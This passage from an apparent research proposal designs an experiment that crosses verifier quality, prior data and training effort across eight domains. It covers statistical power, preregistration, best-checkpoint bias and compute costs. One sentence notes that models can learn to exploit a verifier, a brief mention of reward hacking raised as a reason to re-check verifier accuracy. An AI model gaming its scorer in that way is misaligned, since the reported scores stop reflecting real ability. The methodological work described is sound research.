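The experiment could use four domains where programs can check the answers, such as coding, mathematics, table questions and logic puzzles. The other four could be contract drafting, medical advice, business advice and fiction. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) has already trained one model on mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing with the same settings apart from the scoring method, so the mixture is practical. Experts who had no part in building the judges must grade the final models in the four domains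 where programs can't check the answers.

Researchers can't remove what a base model has already learned about mathematics and coding, so the low level of prior data in those domains means only that they add no extra data. Generated tasks offer a truer low level. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 types of generated task with exact checkers and adjustable difficulty, and a researcher could choose types that the base model has rarely seen. But these tasks are puzzles and exercises, so they can replace only some of the domains where checking is easy.

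The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Verifiability | A better verifier raises scores at both levels of effort, and contracts and advice gain most from it |
| Data | Material from the domain raises scores after identical reinforcement learning, while a better verifier does little without it |
| Effort | Ten times the training raises scores a lot even with the weak verifier |
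| Task structure | Large gaps between domains remain when all three factors are high |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and the experiment would estimate the size of each effect. It would also show whether the causes reinforce each other, for instance if extra training improves performance far more with a strong verifier than with a weak one.

### Why the training run becomes the unit

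Each existing domain has a fixed level of verifiability, so analysts who compare domains get only one case from each. In the crossed design, some training runs on contracts use the strong verifier and others use the weak one. Both groups share whatever is peculiar to contracts, so it cannot explain a difference between them. If researchers randomly assign combinations of domain and verifier to runs, each run is an independent test of the verifier.

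This makes the estimates far more precise. Suppose that the scores of runs with identical settings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimated effect of the verifier is the difference between the average of 96 runs and the average of the other 96. Its standard error is 2 × √(1/96 + 1/96), or about 0.3 points, so the experiment would very probably detect an effect of 1 point. Testing whether the verifier's effect depends on effort requires comparing four groups of 48 runs, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points.

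Varying prior data requires mid-training, which is expensive, so researchers would probably use each starting model for several runs. Those runs would share any random variation from mid-training, so the starting model would be the unit of analysis for prior data. A reasonable compromise is 48 starting models, three for each domain at each level of data, with four runs from each. If the variation from mid-training also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for prior data is about 0.65 points, more than twice that for the verifier.

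### What eight domains cannot settle

These small standard errors apply only to the eight domains in the experiment. To forecast the effect in architecture or nursing, a forecaster needs to know how much it varies between domains. If the verifier's effect has a standard deviation of 6 points across domains, the estimate of its average for domains in general is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Reducing that uncertainty much would require testing more domains, because even a hundred runs of every combination would have little effect on it.

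The researchers also can't assign task structure at random, because it is part of the task. A proof splits into steps, but a business decision often doesn't. If large gaps remain after the other factors are equal, structure could be the reason, but so could anything else the experiment left out. The researchers could test whether the verifier matters more in the four domains that split most easily into steps. However many runs they add, though, they would still be comparing four domains with four others. Even if the verifier mattered more in each of the first four than in any of the rest, that result would occur by chance one time in 70 if structure had no effect.

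Comparing scores between domains is also harder than comparing them within one. A score of 60% on a logic test doesn't represent the same ability as 60% on a contract test. Researchers could measure both against professionals' work, for example by the share of the model's answers that experts prefer to a professional's, but the results would still depend on which professionals they choose.

And because the researchers fix the effort, the experiment measures only direct effects, not the extra investment that a better contract checker might attract.

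### What counts as equal effort

"The same amount of training" can mean the same number of problems, attempts, tokens, computer hours or dollars, and equalising one can leave the others unequal. Cheng and colleagues gave each domain 3,000 problems but trained each model until its scores levelled off, so the number of steps could differ. Answers became shorter during training on code, logic and tables and longer during training on mathematics and science, so with the same number of attempts, the mathematics model would use more computing power than the code model.

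Exchanging one kind of effort for another requires a conversion rate. Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost of reinforcement learning, in tokens of ordinary training, as

5/3 × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

One experiment divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, counting one reinforcement learning problem, with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, as equal to 20,480 tokens of ordinary text. Using most of the compute for mid-training worked best on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, while using most of it for reinforcement learning worked best on much harder ones. The measured effect of effort can therefore depend on the kind of training the compute is used for.

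For the crossed design, a sensible main definition of equal effort would be equal numbers of generated tokens, with equal dollars as a second. A strong judge costs more per answer, so an equal dollar budget would buy fewer attempts. Matching tokens measures how a better verifier affects learning, while matching dollars is closer to the choice a company faces.

Extra prior data also makes the same contract tasks easier for a model, which can make training on them more or less productive. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning extended their models' abilities when the problems were just beyond what the models had mastered, but not when the problems were too easy or far too hard. If researchers give the model with extra data harder tasks to match the other copies' success rate, they remove part of the data's effect, just as controlling for a mediator would. They should use the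 same tasks for every copy and treat matched difficulty as a separate check.

In experiments with very small networks, Tsiokos (2026, *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*) called two runs matched only if they had the same code, data stream, starting values, tests and number of updates, and differed only in the factor under study.

### Decisions to make before the first run

Tsiokos also registered his measurements and pass criteria before each of his six studies. The crossed design needs this too, because it produces 192 models with scores in eight domains, and someone could support almost any explanation by choosing among the results afterwards. The registration should list the domains, the tasks, the main outcome for each domain and the smallest effect that would matter. It should also include each verifier's measured accuracy before training and how often researchers will measure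 it again, since models can learn to exploit a verifier.

Test scores fluctuate between saved versions of a model, so reporting the best version tends to overstate performance, and more so when more versions are tested. Cheng and colleagues tested their models every 10 steps and reported the version with the best average, and Runwal and colleagues also reported the best version from each run. Suppose the fluctuations are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers tested every 10 steps, the best of 6 scores from a 60-step run would be about 2.5 points too high on average, and the best of 60 scores from a 600-step run about 4.6 points too high. The longer runs would appear to gain about 2 points over the shorter ones even if the extra training had done nothing. Reporting the final version of every model, as Tsiokos did in his full training runs, avoids this problem.

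The experiment also needs a few control runs with random scores, in addition to the 192.

### What it would cost

Yin and colleagues used 20 to 27 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) for each 60-step run on a 4-billion-parameter model. If a 600-step run takes ten times as many GPU-hours, 96 runs of each length would take about 21,000 to 29,000 GPU-hours in total.

Mid-training roughly doubles the compute required. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 27 billion tokens, the number Runwal and colleagues used, therefore takes about 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 450 hours on a GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the 48 starting models would need about 22,000 GPU-hours. Researchers could probably save more than half of that by using fewer tokens, because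 in one of Runwal and colleagues' tests, 10.5 billion tokens produced most of the gain in mathematics that 26 billion did.

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, all this computing would cost about $130,000 to $150,000. Judging would cost more:

- **Model judges.** With about 1,000 answers per step, the strong judges in the four domains without programs would score around 16 million answers. At one cent each, that is about $160,000.
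- **Experts.** If two experts spend 10 minutes on each of 100 answers from each of the 96 final models in those domains, they need 3,200 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $320,000, and lawyers may charge several times as much.

The total is therefore around $600,000, most of it for the domains that are hard to check. That expense may be one reason published experiments include so few of these domains.

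Longer training would take much more computing. Yin and colleagues report that General-Reasoner, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on questions from many subjects, took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so 192 runs of that size would take 288,000. Cheng and colleagues' full-scale runs each used 160 GPUs for about three days, or some 11,500 GPU-hours, so 192 of those would take 2.2 million and cost more than $6 million. That is a lot for a university but very little for a company that spends billions on computing.

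### From small models to frontier models

Some of the findings hold across model sizes. Cheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern of spillovers at 7 and 32 billion parameters, though tabular tasks benefited somewhat more from other domains in the larger model. Yin and colleagues found the same contrast between mathematics and conversation at 4 and 8 billion. But all four models belong to the Qwen family, and Gemma responded in the opposite way to the same mathematics training, so the findings may not generalise to other families.

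The amount of training may matter more than the size of the model. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 chat requests raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%, and 5,000 raised it only to 79.2%. Short runs like these mostly bring out what a model already knows, and a weak verifier may be good enough for that. Frontier developers train for much longer, on tasks that can take hours, and a model that has already made the easy gains might depend far more on accurate scores. If so, the crossed design could underestimate the importance of verifiability at the frontier.

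Researchers could look for such a trend by extending some of the long runs and repeating two domains with a larger model, which would take 48 more runs. If the verifier's effect grows as training increases, the small experiment gives a lower bound. If the effect shrinks or changes direction, only a developer could find out what happens at the frontier, by running a few of the combinations on its own model.
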